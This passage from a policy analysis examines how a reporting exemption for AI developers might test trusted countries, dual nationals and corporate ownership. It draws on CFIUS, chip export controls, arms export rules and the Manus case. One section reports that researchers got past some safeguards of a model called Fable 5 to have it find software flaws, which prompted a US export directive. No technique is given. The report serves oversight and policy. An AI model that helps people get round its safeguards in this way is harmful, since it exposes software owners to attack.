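The second model concerned exports of the chips used to train and run AI models. On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 allies and partners in the top tier would have faced almost no limits on buying advanced chips, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the UK.

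The bottom tier held arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, which could buy no chips. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where each had a cap on its total imports. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and would refuse them after that, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. A country could raise its cap by reaching an understanding with the US government. Chip buyers could also get more if they met strict security standards and agreed to report to BIS.

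BIS based the tiers on the risk that buyers would divert or misuse the chips, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Judging countries by this risk, rather than by whether they share intelligence with the United States, produced a longer list that included all four excepted states and 14 others.

The list placed ten European Union member states in the top tier and left out the other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and the Baltic states. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, objected in a joint statement on January 13, 2025, two days before publication. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU Council at the time, also protested.

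The split also conflicted with the EU's single market. A French cloud company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Lyon but would have needed American permission to install the same chips in Warsaw. Because there are no customs checks between the two cities, the US government would have had to rely on companies to follow the rule.

Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, but several large American technology firms said it held back American business without addressing the security problem.

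In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". But BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 19, 2026. Until then, companies could not be sure whether parts of it that repeated earlier guidance still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

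### Chip exports since May 2025

After the announcement, chip exports continued under older rules. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another arms-embargoed state. Poland was not one of the 40, so Polish buyers no longer faced a possible cap, even though their government had changed nothing.

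BIS then changed its treatment of particular countries three times in 2026. In January it eased its policy on China. Its default had been to deny licences for high-performance AI chips, but it now considers some case by case if the exporter meets conditions on supply, security and testing, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). One aim was to support the export of American AI technology.

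In July BIS promoted the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members get the most favourable licence exceptions in US export control. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its role in a recent American military operation, its commitment to effective export controls, and its close commercial ties with the United States.

For advanced chips and the main licence exception, the UAE's promotion benefits only the UAE government and commercial entities that BIS has approved, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* corrects press reports that the rule had made controlled goods licence-free for the whole country. BIS has to approve each recipient by name, so the country's place on the list only allows its companies to apply.

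The most recent rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees too high a risk that somebody will divert them to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

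Singapore's inclusion shows how far trust depends on the subject. Singapore has been a close American defence partner for decades, but it is also a large trading hub for goods bound elsewhere, and good relations between the two governments don't stop a private company from reselling servers.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule makes an exception for a buyer in one of the five countries if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports with detailed product information. The exporter does not need a licence but must still report, so officials can follow where the chips go, whereas an exemption from an AI reporting duty would remove the report itself.

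For the UAE, the November rule requires a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). When a licence is needed, BIS will presume approval. Certain chip designers also get easier treatment if their headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two country groups, one of which is A:5. Israel is in neither group, so its designers cannot qualify that way, but the wording of the test apparently allows a designer from the UAE to qualify.

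Another part of the rule applies everywhere, including in France and Japan. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed states more computing power than a set limit, equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

### The three-country defence exemption

The third model covers weapons and military technology. Since September 1, 2024, companies in Australia, the UK and the United States have been able to trade many defence items with each other without an American licence for each transfer. The exemption is in section 126.7 of the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations and supports AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership.

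Congress set the conditions in the defence authorisation act it passed in December 2023. The State Department had to find that Australia and the UK had export controls comparable to America's, and that each had created a matching exemption for American exporters. Australia tightened its export control law in 2024 to meet that standard. The department made both findings in August 2024, before any company could use the exemption. CFIUS, by contrast, had let Britain's exemption take effect before making its findings.

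A company in one of the three countries doesn't qualify automatically. Australian and British recipients must enrol as authorised users, and American ones must be registered with the State Department and not barred from defence trade. The goods must stay within the three countries. Some of the most sensitive items, including certain missile technology, are on an Excluded Technologies List and still need a licence. Canada has a separate and much older exemption, and New Zealand has none, though it is on the CFIUS list.

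The most useful part of the defence exemption for AI reporting may be its list of excluded items. Missile technology is on the list and still needs a licence, while ordinary parts do not need one. A legislature could similarly waive an allied developer's routine summaries but still require it to report every critical safety incident.

### What each list measured

The table compares how five countries fare. The Diffusion Rule column describes a rule that never came into operation for chip buyers.

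| Country | Acquisitions: CFIUS excepted state | Chip exports: Diffusion Rule tier (2025) | Chip exports: position since November 2026 | Defence trade: three-country exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Top | No licence based on destination | No |
| Japan | No | Top | No licence based on destination | No |
| Poland | No | Middle | No licence based on destination | No |
| Singapore | No | Middle | Licence, except for US-headquartered buyers | No |
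| UAE | No | Middle | Licence, except among preapproved entities | No |

France and Japan have the same results throughout. Both are treaty allies with their own investment screening laws, so they are probably off the CFIUS list because of the first part of the test, where Treasury stresses intelligence sharing and defence industry ties. A foreign government can reform its screening law fairly quickly, but it can't join the Five Eyes through legislation alone.

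The Diffusion Rule put Poland in its middle tier even though Poland is a NATO member. US officials were trying to predict where chips might leak, and a military alliance is little evidence of how well a country's customs officers and resellers prevent that. The UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but it gained a favoured place partly through military cooperation, commercial ties and a promise to control exports. That promise is weaker evidence than the findings the State Department had to make about Australian and British law.

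None of these lists measures how well a country supervises AI safety. CFIUS considers how a government screens investors, and the State Department considered how Australia and the UK control arms exports. BIS cited defence, trade and the protection of technology when it promoted the UAE.

The Diffusion Rule came closest. It included the first American export controls on model weights, and it let companies in the middle tier earn larger allocations by meeting security standards. Those standards could have made dangerous models harder to steal, but they applied to companies, not countries. The list of 18 countries did not depend on whether a government required developers to report incidents or employed anyone who could evaluate a model.

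If New York used the CFIUS list to exempt AI developers, it would exempt an Australian developer even though Australia has only announced plans for a reporting law. It would not exempt a French developer, although that developer may already owe incident reports under the EU's AI Act. The Diffusion Rule's list would exempt the French developer but not a Polish one, even though both owe the same reports to the AI Office in Brussels.

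A list for this purpose would need its own version of the second CFIUS test. Officials could examine whether a country requires comparable incident reports, whether an office there has the staff to check them, and whether it would pass on an urgent report within hours. The EU would then count as one jurisdiction for the most capable models, which would avoid the split that the Commission objected to in 2025. Because the US has no federal reporting duty, European officials might have to list California instead of the United States, and decide whether to add New York and Illinois once their laws take effect.

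Someone would also have to judge which countries to trust. CFIUS draws on several federal departments and on intelligence that a state agency doesn't have. New York's Department of Financial Services has long supervised banks and insurers but has never judged foreign AI regulators. A state that kept its own list of trusted countries would also invite a constitutional challenge.

Whoever keeps the list should plan for removals, because the American export lists changed quickly. BIS released its latest rule on November 16, 2026, and three days later sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. An AI developer that lost its exemption might need longer to prepare its first quarterly summary, but it could start reporting new incidents immediately.

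A fixed expiry date would help catch slower changes. The CFIUS rules let a finding stand until the committee decides to act, so a country could weaken its screening and stay on the list because nobody had reviewed it again. If each listing lapsed after two years, officials would have to check before renewing it that the foreign regulator was still receiving reports and passing on the urgent ones.

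## Testing individuals by nationality, and the problem of dual nationals

A list of trusted countries is only useful if officials can tell who belongs to them. For an AI company, that can mean checking the nationality of a founder who owns a third of the shares, the directors who vote on strategy, and the engineers who could copy the model's weights. Some of these people will have more than one nationality, so a drafter who exempts "nationals of a trusted country" has to decide how to treat someone who is also a national of an untrusted one.

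As with the country lists, the existing examples come from fields other than AI. Four American rules on investment, exports and travel can produce four different results for the same person.

### Investors, directors and employees

CFIUS considers nationality when an individual invests in a sensitive American business. If a company seeks the relief for excepted investors, CFIUS also considers the nationality of its directors and of anyone who holds 10 percent or more of it. It does not ask about the nationality of ordinary employees.

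Export control law covers employees. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. The company may need a licence for this "deemed export" even though the technology has not left the United States.

A nationality test for exemption from AI reporting could apply to a company's owners, its directors, or everyone with access to a model. An owner or director might pressure the company to hide an incident, while an engineer might steal the model's weights without the directors knowing. Testing owners and directors would cover perhaps a few dozen people, but testing everyone with access could cover thousands.

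### One engineer under four rules

Suppose an engineer called Laleh was born in Tehran, moved to Toronto and became a Canadian citizen, then moved to London and became British. She is still an Iranian national. She wants to invest in an American chip designer, work with American technology, and visit California.

US Treasury rules on foreign investment treat a foreign individual as an excepted investor only if she is a national of an excepted state and "not also a national" of any foreign state that is not excepted. Canada and the UK are excepted states, but Laleh does not qualify because she is also an Iranian national. A Canadian who was also French would not qualify either, because France is not an excepted state. If Laleh bought 8 percent of the chip designer and took a board seat, CFIUS could review the deal.

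The test applies only to foreign nationals, which the rules define as anyone who is not a US national. If Laleh had become American instead of British, CFIUS would not count her as a foreign person, despite her Iranian citizenship.

An investor must also keep meeting the nationality test for three years after the deal. If a Canadian with no other nationality took French citizenship in the second year, she would lose her status for that deal, retroactive to the day it closed. She would keep it if the only change was that CFIUS had removed Canada from its list.

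For technology with civilian uses, the Commerce Department's BIS looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). Laleh became British last, so an American employer could show her whatever it could send to the UK. In a similar example from BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian becomes British and keeps his Indian citizenship. BIS treats him as British, and would even if he had only permanent residence in the UK.

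Under this rule, the order in which a person acquired their citizenships matters. A woman born British who later became an Iranian citizen by marriage would normally count as Iranian, even if she had no other connection with Iran. If a person's status is uncertain, BIS can look at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person has "stronger ties" to.

The Commerce Department's inspector general recommended a stricter test based on country of birth. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the inspector general worried that people from sensitive countries could get access to technology without scrutiny by holding a second citizenship or permanent residency. BIS rejected the recommendation, which would have treated Laleh as Iranian for export purposes for as long as she remained a foreign national.

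Under the State Department's rules for military technology, more of Laleh's past matters. Releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to every country where that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", according to the text on CustomsMobile. Showing Laleh a missile drawing in California would count as an export to Iran, Canada and the UK. The United States bans arms exports to Iran, so her employer would be very unlikely to get a licence.

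According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the State Department has proposed counting only current citizenships and residencies, because in its experience former ones should not automatically count. That would help someone who had given up Iranian citizenship, but not Laleh.

She would have a better chance at a British company that already had permission to receive the data. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* sets out three ways for such a company to share military technology with dual nationals:

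- It can share unclassified items with regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. Laleh doesn't qualify.
- If local law prevents it from sorting staff that way, it can share unclassified items with employees who have a security clearance from the host government. It can also screen employees itself for "substantive contacts" with prohibited countries and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.
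- It can share classified items with British or Australian dual nationals who have a clearance at the equivalent of SECRET or above, if it belongs to the three-country defence exemption.

The rule says that nationality alone does not bar an employee, but it presumes a risk if she has substantive contacts with people from prohibited countries. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home there, income from it, and continuing contact with its nationals. If Laleh visits her parents in Tehran every summer, her employer might have to exclude her. Guidance from the DDTC, the State Department office that licenses arms exports, calls the test "a discretionary standard", so two employers could reach different decisions about the same visits.

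Laleh could handle classified American defence items in Britain if she had a high enough clearance and the right employer, but she could not use the CFIUS relief to buy 8 percent of a chip company. A government would investigate her before giving her a clearance, while the CFIUS rule relies on her citizenships and a few checks on past violations.

For her trip to California, Laleh might hope to use the Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of Britain and some other countries visit the United States without a visa. Since January 2016, the program has excluded people who are also nationals of certain states, initially Iran, Iraq, Sudan and Syria. Exceptions exist for people who merely travelled to those countries on military or official duty, but not for dual nationals, according to *FAQs Visa Waiver Program Improvement and Terrorist Travel Prevention Act*. A British army officer with Iranian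 citizenship through his father would therefore need a visa.

Laleh could still apply for a visa. The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy there, told travellers who lost the waiver that they could do this. She could probably also fly on her Canadian passport, because Canadians generally enter the US without visas under separate rules.

| Rule | Nationalities that count | Result for Laleh | Result if she gave up Iranian citizenship |
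|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS excepted investor (acquisitions) | All current ones | Fails because of Iran | Meets the nationality test |
| Commercial exports, data shown in the US | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | British | British |
| Arms exports, data shown in the US | All citizenships, past and present, and current residencies | Iranian, Canadian and British | The same, unless the proposed change takes effect |
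| Arms exports, work for an approved British company | All current ones, but screening or a clearance can be enough | Depends on her contacts or clearance | Qualifies as a national only of NATO countries |
| Visa Waiver Program (travel) | All current ones, checked against a short list of excluded states | Needs a visa on her British passport | Needs no visa, unless she has been to Iran since March 2011 |

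The answers differ partly because some of these rules list trusted countries and others list distrusted ones. A French-Canadian investor fails the CFIUS test because France isn't on its list of four trusted countries, but she can use the Visa Waiver Program because France isn't on that program's list of excluded states. For most dual nationals, whether a rule lists trusted or distrusted countries matters more than how it counts their citizenships.

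The consequences of failing also differ. An investor who fails the CFIUS test can still invest, but the committee can review the deal. Treasury stressed that failing does not mean officials have judged somebody a threat. An employee who fails an export test may be unable to do her job until her employer gets a licence, so a strict rule would harm her more than it would the investor.

A developer that failed the test for an AI reporting exemption would only have to file the same reports as its competitors. This mild consequence makes a strict test of owners and directors easier to defend. But if a company could lose its exemption because of one engineer's citizenship, it would have a reason not to hire her.

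### Whom a nationality test misses and wrongly flags

A nationality test works if people's citizenships are a good guide to whether they would act for a hostile government. One problem is that the test can miss people who are vulnerable to coercion. A Canadian engineer who has given up Iranian citizenship would pass the CFIUS test even if his parents lived in Tehran, where the authorities could threaten them. Laleh would still fail if her whole family had moved to Toronto. The State Department's screening addresses the risk more directly because it covers people's contacts, but it also makes ordinary family visits look suspicious.

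Foreign governments can also pay people who have no other connection to them. A test of foreign nationality would not have flagged Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for more than $2 million before the FBI arrested him in 1994.

Some people can buy a trusted nationality. Malta ran a scheme that gave citizenship to foreigners who paid and invested enough, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in April 2025. If an AI law had treated all EU nationals as trusted, anyone who got Maltese citizenship this way would have qualified.

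The American rules differ in how they would treat a purchased passport. Suppose a Russian investor buys citizenship in a trusted country. A rule like CFIUS's would exclude him unless he renounced his Russian citizenship. The commercial export rule would count only his new citizenship either way, unless BIS thought his status uncertain. The present arms export rule would still count Russia because he once held its citizenship, but it would also count Russia for a dissident who had left thirty years earlier.

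That dissident is an example of the opposite error. Refugees may have more reason than anyone to oppose the government they fled, but many are still its nationals. The commercial export rule exempts US permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum in the United States. The CFIUS definition has no such exception, so an Iranian refugee who had become a Canadian citizen would fail it until she gave up her Iranian citizenship.

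A dual Canadian-Iranian national might not be able to renounce her Iranian citizenship, because Iranian law requires government permission. Some other countries make renunciation similarly hard. Under a strict dual-national rule, the Iranian government could therefore decide whether a Canadian citizen qualified for an American exemption. Drafters could avoid this by having the rule ignore a citizenship that a person has tried to renounce, or one that she got at birth and has never used.

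Known insider cases aren't enough to show how well nationality predicts theft. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked at Google, with stealing AI trade secrets. Supporters of nationality tests could cite his case to counter the Ames case. But court cases only involve people investigators caught, and investigators may watch some nationalities more closely. To compare risks, researchers would also need to know how many people of each nationality had similar access and did nothing wrong.

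In 2019–20 several investors asked Treasury to rely less on nationality and create a "trusted investor" category for people from unlisted states, based on their record with CFIUS and whether they had kept to earlier agreements. Treasury refused, saying that requiring a link to an excepted state gave businesses the clearest rule and encouraged allies to improve their own screening. It added that an investor's record was better suited to deciding who must file than to deciding which deals CFIUS could review. An AI reporting exemption determines who must file, so Treasury's argument leaves room for a test based on a developer's record.

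### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government ordered an AI company to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. The order did not create or waive any reporting duty, but it showed how hard it can be to sort people by nationality, even for a large and technically skilled company.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Trump administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

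On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including through deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

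The letter made no exception for allies, so a British user needed a licence just as a Chinese user did. But it may have exempted some immigrants. Anthropic described the order as covering foreign nationals, but the commercial export rules normally define "foreign person" more narrowly, leaving out green-card holders and refugees.

Anthropic cut off both models for every customer, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

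Checking users at login would not have been enough. A guide in The National Law Review points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, such as sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. An American business might pay for the account while its Canadian staff use the model through a tool that doesn't check their identity.

The government first relaxed the order on June 26, when Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter did not cover Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

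By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It still disputed that the technique had been dangerous, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration attack. In return for the government lifting the export controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

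The government's legal authority was uncertain throughout. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country, and BIS had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The shutdown doesn't prove that companies can never check nationality, because Anthropic had no warning. With several months' notice, it could have asked users for identity documents, as banks do. But a passport cannot prove that its holder has no other nationality, which is what a rule like CFIUS's requires. Treasury does not issue certificates to excepted investors either, so they have to judge for themselves whether they qualify.

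An exemption for trusted countries would not have solved Anthropic's problem, because the company would still have had to work out which users were British or Canadian. The June 26 letter avoided this by naming organisations and admitting their foreign employees of any nationality. A reporting exemption could also name companies, so regulators would not have to check every employee's nationality.

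In the deal that ended the directive, the government dropped a restriction based on nationality, and the developer promised to give it more information. Under a reporting exemption for allies, the government would instead give up information because of the developer's nationality.

### What employers may ask

Anthropic could at least have checked its own employees, since American employers must verify that new staff are allowed to work in the United States. But employment law limits what a company can do with that information.

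Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code generally bans employers from refusing to hire protected people, or firing them, because of their citizenship status. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum, and most permanent residents. It does not protect permanent residents who wait too long to apply for citizenship, or foreigners on temporary work visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans larger employers from discriminating by national origin, which can include treating people worse because of where they were born.

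The commercial export rules mostly avoid a conflict with section 1324b because they do not apply to the groups it protects. BIS also says that its rules do not regulate hiring. A company can employ an Iranian engineer on a work visa, but it must get a licence before showing her technology that would need a licence for export to Iran.

Section 1324b makes an exception if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires an employer to discriminate by citizenship. The June directive probably fell under that exception while it was in force, because Anthropic faced penalties for giving foreign employees access.

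A reporting exemption would be different because no company would have to use it. Suppose New York exempted developers whose staff were all nationals of trusted countries, and a laboratory dismissed an Iranian refugee to qualify. The dismissal would probably violate section 1324b, because the law would not have required it. The laboratory could have kept her and filed its reports.

Foreign developers would also have to follow their own countries' laws. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, and Ontario's Human Rights Code bans discrimination based on citizenship. An exemption in New York law would not excuse a Toronto laboratory that broke the Ontario code to qualify for it.

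American arms export rules have already conflicted with anti-discrimination law in other countries. Until 2011 they effectively made foreign companies collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth, as Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) describes. A naturalised British engineer born in China could lose access to a project because of his birthplace, even where local law banned such treatment, according to Export Law Blog. Defence contractors in Australia asked state tribunals for exemptions from anti-discrimination law so that they could comply with the American rules, and workers in Canada brought human rights complaints.

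The State Department conceded in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* that the policy had created "a tremendous administrative burden" and "evolved into a human rights issue". Its solution, in May 2011, was the screening for substantive contacts that Laleh's British employer could use. This screening reduced the conflict with foreign discrimination law, but employers now have to ask about holidays, homes and friendships and keep the answers for five years.

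A legislature could avoid most of these problems by applying the nationality test only to the people who own or direct a developer. Employees with access to the model weights would still pose a risk, but the developer can reduce it by limiting who can copy the weights and logging every attempt, regardless of nationality.

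## Testing companies by headquarters, ownership and control

Other companies and investment funds own much of the stock in large AI developers, and they have no citizenship that officials can look up. Officials have to work out a company's nationality from where it registered, where its managers work, who owns it and who can overrule its board. Companies can usually change the most easily checked of these facts with the least difficulty.

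The CFIUS test for excepted investors is again the most detailed model. It uses nearly all of these facts when the investor is a company.

### Registration, head office and parent

A company's place of incorporation is the country under whose law it exists. Officials can look it up in a public register within minutes. But a developer in an untrusted country could set up a London subsidiary for a small fee and transfer its model there, and the subsidiary would count as British.

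The principal place of business is harder to fake. CFIUS defines it as the main location from which managers direct the company, according to the text on CustomsMobile. For an investment fund, it is the place from which the general partner, the firm that manages the fund, directs the fund's activities. This test would exclude a London subsidiary whose managers all worked in Beijing, although the group could move a few executives to London.

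The CFIUS definition includes a check on false claims. If a company directs its business from the United States but its latest filing with another authority listed a head office abroad, CFIUS uses the foreign address unless the company can show that it has since moved. The check applies only to claims of a US location, so a company claiming to be based in London would not face it. An AI law could extend the check to every trusted country by comparing a developer's claim with its tax and company filings.

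Officials can also classify a developer by its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, as American chip export rules do. A London subsidiary of a Beijing company would then count as Chinese wherever its managers worked.

A parent test depends on how the law defines a parent. CFIUS rules define it as anyone with at least 50 percent of a company's votes, profits or assets on dissolution, or the general partner of a fund. If a Chinese company held 49 percent of a London developer and four unrelated British investors shared the rest, the developer would have no parent under that definition. A law that tested only for parents and headquarters would treat it as British.

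### Manus and the limits of headquarters

Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, began as a Chinese product. Butterfly Effect, the company behind it, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The move helped it get around American technology and investment controls, raise money from US venture capital firms, and use advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim.

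Meta announced on December 29, 2025 that it had acquired Manus, for a reported $2 billion. Manus then had its head office in Singapore and a parent company in California, so its registration, offices and parent would not have linked it to China. But in March 2026 Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's three co-founders from leaving the country, according to Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus*. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's economic planning agency announced on April 27 that the country's foreign investment reviewers had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

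Meta complied. In June it put up a data firewall and told staff to stop using Manus, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). By August 12, Tencent and other original shareholders had bought the company back, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that Manus resumed independent operations on September 1 with its founders still in charge.

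The location of Manus's headquarters was therefore poor evidence of which government could put pressure on it. The Chinese government could do so without a shareholding or a board seat, because it could stop the founders from travelling. Meta may also have had its own reasons to comply, since it sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies.

The Manus case has limits as a guide to AI reporting. China intervened in the company's sale, and nobody has reported that it tried to influence what Manus told safety regulators. Manus also builds on other companies' models, so it would probably not have to report as a frontier developer. But a government that can reverse a completed $2 billion acquisition could probably also persuade a founder to keep quiet about an incident.

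Manus's ownership may now be more informative than the location of its head office. In June its original investors were planning to buy it back from Meta, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July Tencent was in talks to take the largest stake, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (2026). It is unclear whether either plan went ahead. If Chinese companies now own most of Manus, an ownership test would exclude it from the exemption even if its head office stayed in Singapore.

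### The excepted-investor test for companies

CFIUS looks at ownership and directors as well as addresses. Under the version of the regulation in force in February 2026, a company is an excepted investor if it meets five conditions when the deal closes:

- It exists under the law of one of the four excepted states or of the United States.
- Its principal place of business is in one of those countries.
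- At least 75 percent of its directors, and at least 75 percent of its board observers, are US nationals or people whose only nationalities are of excepted states. Observers attend board meetings but don't vote.
- No foreign person outside the qualifying group holds 10 percent or more of its votes, its profits or its assets on dissolution, or could control it in some other way.
- Qualifying owners hold at least 80 percent of its votes, profits and assets on dissolution. If its shares trade mainly on an exchange in an excepted state or the United States, a majority is enough.

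CFIUS requires every parent of the company to meet the same conditions. If a Canadian group owned 55 percent of a British company, CFIUS would also apply those conditions to the Canadian group's board and shareholders.

Treasury relaxed the definition after public comments on its 2019 proposal. JD Supra's *The Golden Ticket* describes an earlier version that required every director and observer to qualify and applied the test for large holders to stakes of 5 percent or more.

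Suppose New York exempted AI developers that met the current CFIUS conditions, and an unlisted British developer applied. British, Canadian and American owners hold 82 percent of it, and a French fund and an Emirati fund hold 9 percent each. Each owner's share of the profits and assets matches its share of the votes. Six of the eight directors qualify, which is exactly 75 percent.

The developer passes, but some small changes would make it fail.

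| Situation | Qualifying ownership | Largest non-qualifying holder or group | Qualifying directors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 82% | 9% | 6 of 8 | Passes |
| France joins the list | 91% | 9% | 6 of 8 | Passes |
| French fund buys another 1% from a Canadian owner | 81% | 10% | 6 of 8 | Fails |
| One qualifying director resigns | 82% | 9% | 5 of 7 (71%) | Fails |
| French and Emirati funds agree to vote together | 82% | 18% | 6 of 8 | Fails |
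| The two funds vote together and France is on the list | 91% | 9%, within a group holding 18% | 6 of 8 | Fails |

Adding France to the list raises qualifying ownership to 91 percent, but the developer still fails if the two funds vote together. Every foreign member of a group that holds 10 percent or more has to qualify, and the Emirati fund still wouldn't. Under the stricter earlier version, the developer would have failed from the start, because two directors did not qualify and both funds held more than 5 percent.

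A developer may fail the 10 percent condition even if an investor holds less than 10 percent of the votes. Venture investors often negotiate a right to get their money back before other shareholders if a company closes. An Emirati fund with 9 percent of the votes might therefore be entitled to more than 10 percent of the assets on dissolution, and the developer would not meet the condition.

The test treats all non-qualifying owners alike, so the French and Emirati stakes count equally against the developer, as would a Chinese stake of the same size. CFIUS also withholds the status from companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which covers foreign companies and other bodies subject to special export restrictions. But this check applies only to the company itself, its parents and the companies of which it is a parent, so a listed company could apparently hold 9 percent of the British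 developer without disqualifying it.

The ownership condition is much looser for companies on a stock exchange. Treasury's lower threshold makes some sense for them, because thousands of small shareholders trade their shares every day and a company can't easily check them all. For AI reporting, though, it would let a developer pass with nearly half its shares held by untrusted investors. A London-listed developer, for example, could pass with 51 percent qualifying ownership and five unrelated private investors from China holding 9.8 percent each.

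### Adding up small holdings

A threshold for individual holders is easy to avoid if an investor can split its stake among several companies. CFIUS therefore adds together the holdings of foreign investors who are related, have a formal or informal arrangement to act together, or belong to the national or regional governments of a single state. If a fund controlled by Abu Dhabi and another controlled by Dubai each held 5 percent of the British developer, CFIUS would treat them as one Emirati holder with 10 percent, and the developer would fail the test.

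Private investors are harder to group. Two funds in Paris may vote the same way because they have agreed to, or because each separately thinks it is the best decision. The regulation covers informal arrangements, but an official would need evidence of one, such as messages between the funds.

American export control law adds up owners' stakes differently. On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the Affiliates Rule, which would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties together own at least 50 percent. Previously, a parent's restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary. The Bureau modelled the ownership test on one that the Treasury's sanctions office has long used, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

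If one listed company owned 30 percent of a foreign chip buyer and another owned 20 percent, the rule would cover the buyer even if the two owners had never coordinated. CFIUS would add the same stakes together only if the owners were related, had an arrangement or belonged to the same government. If several listed parties owned a company, it would face the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them, even if the owner under those restrictions held a smaller stake.

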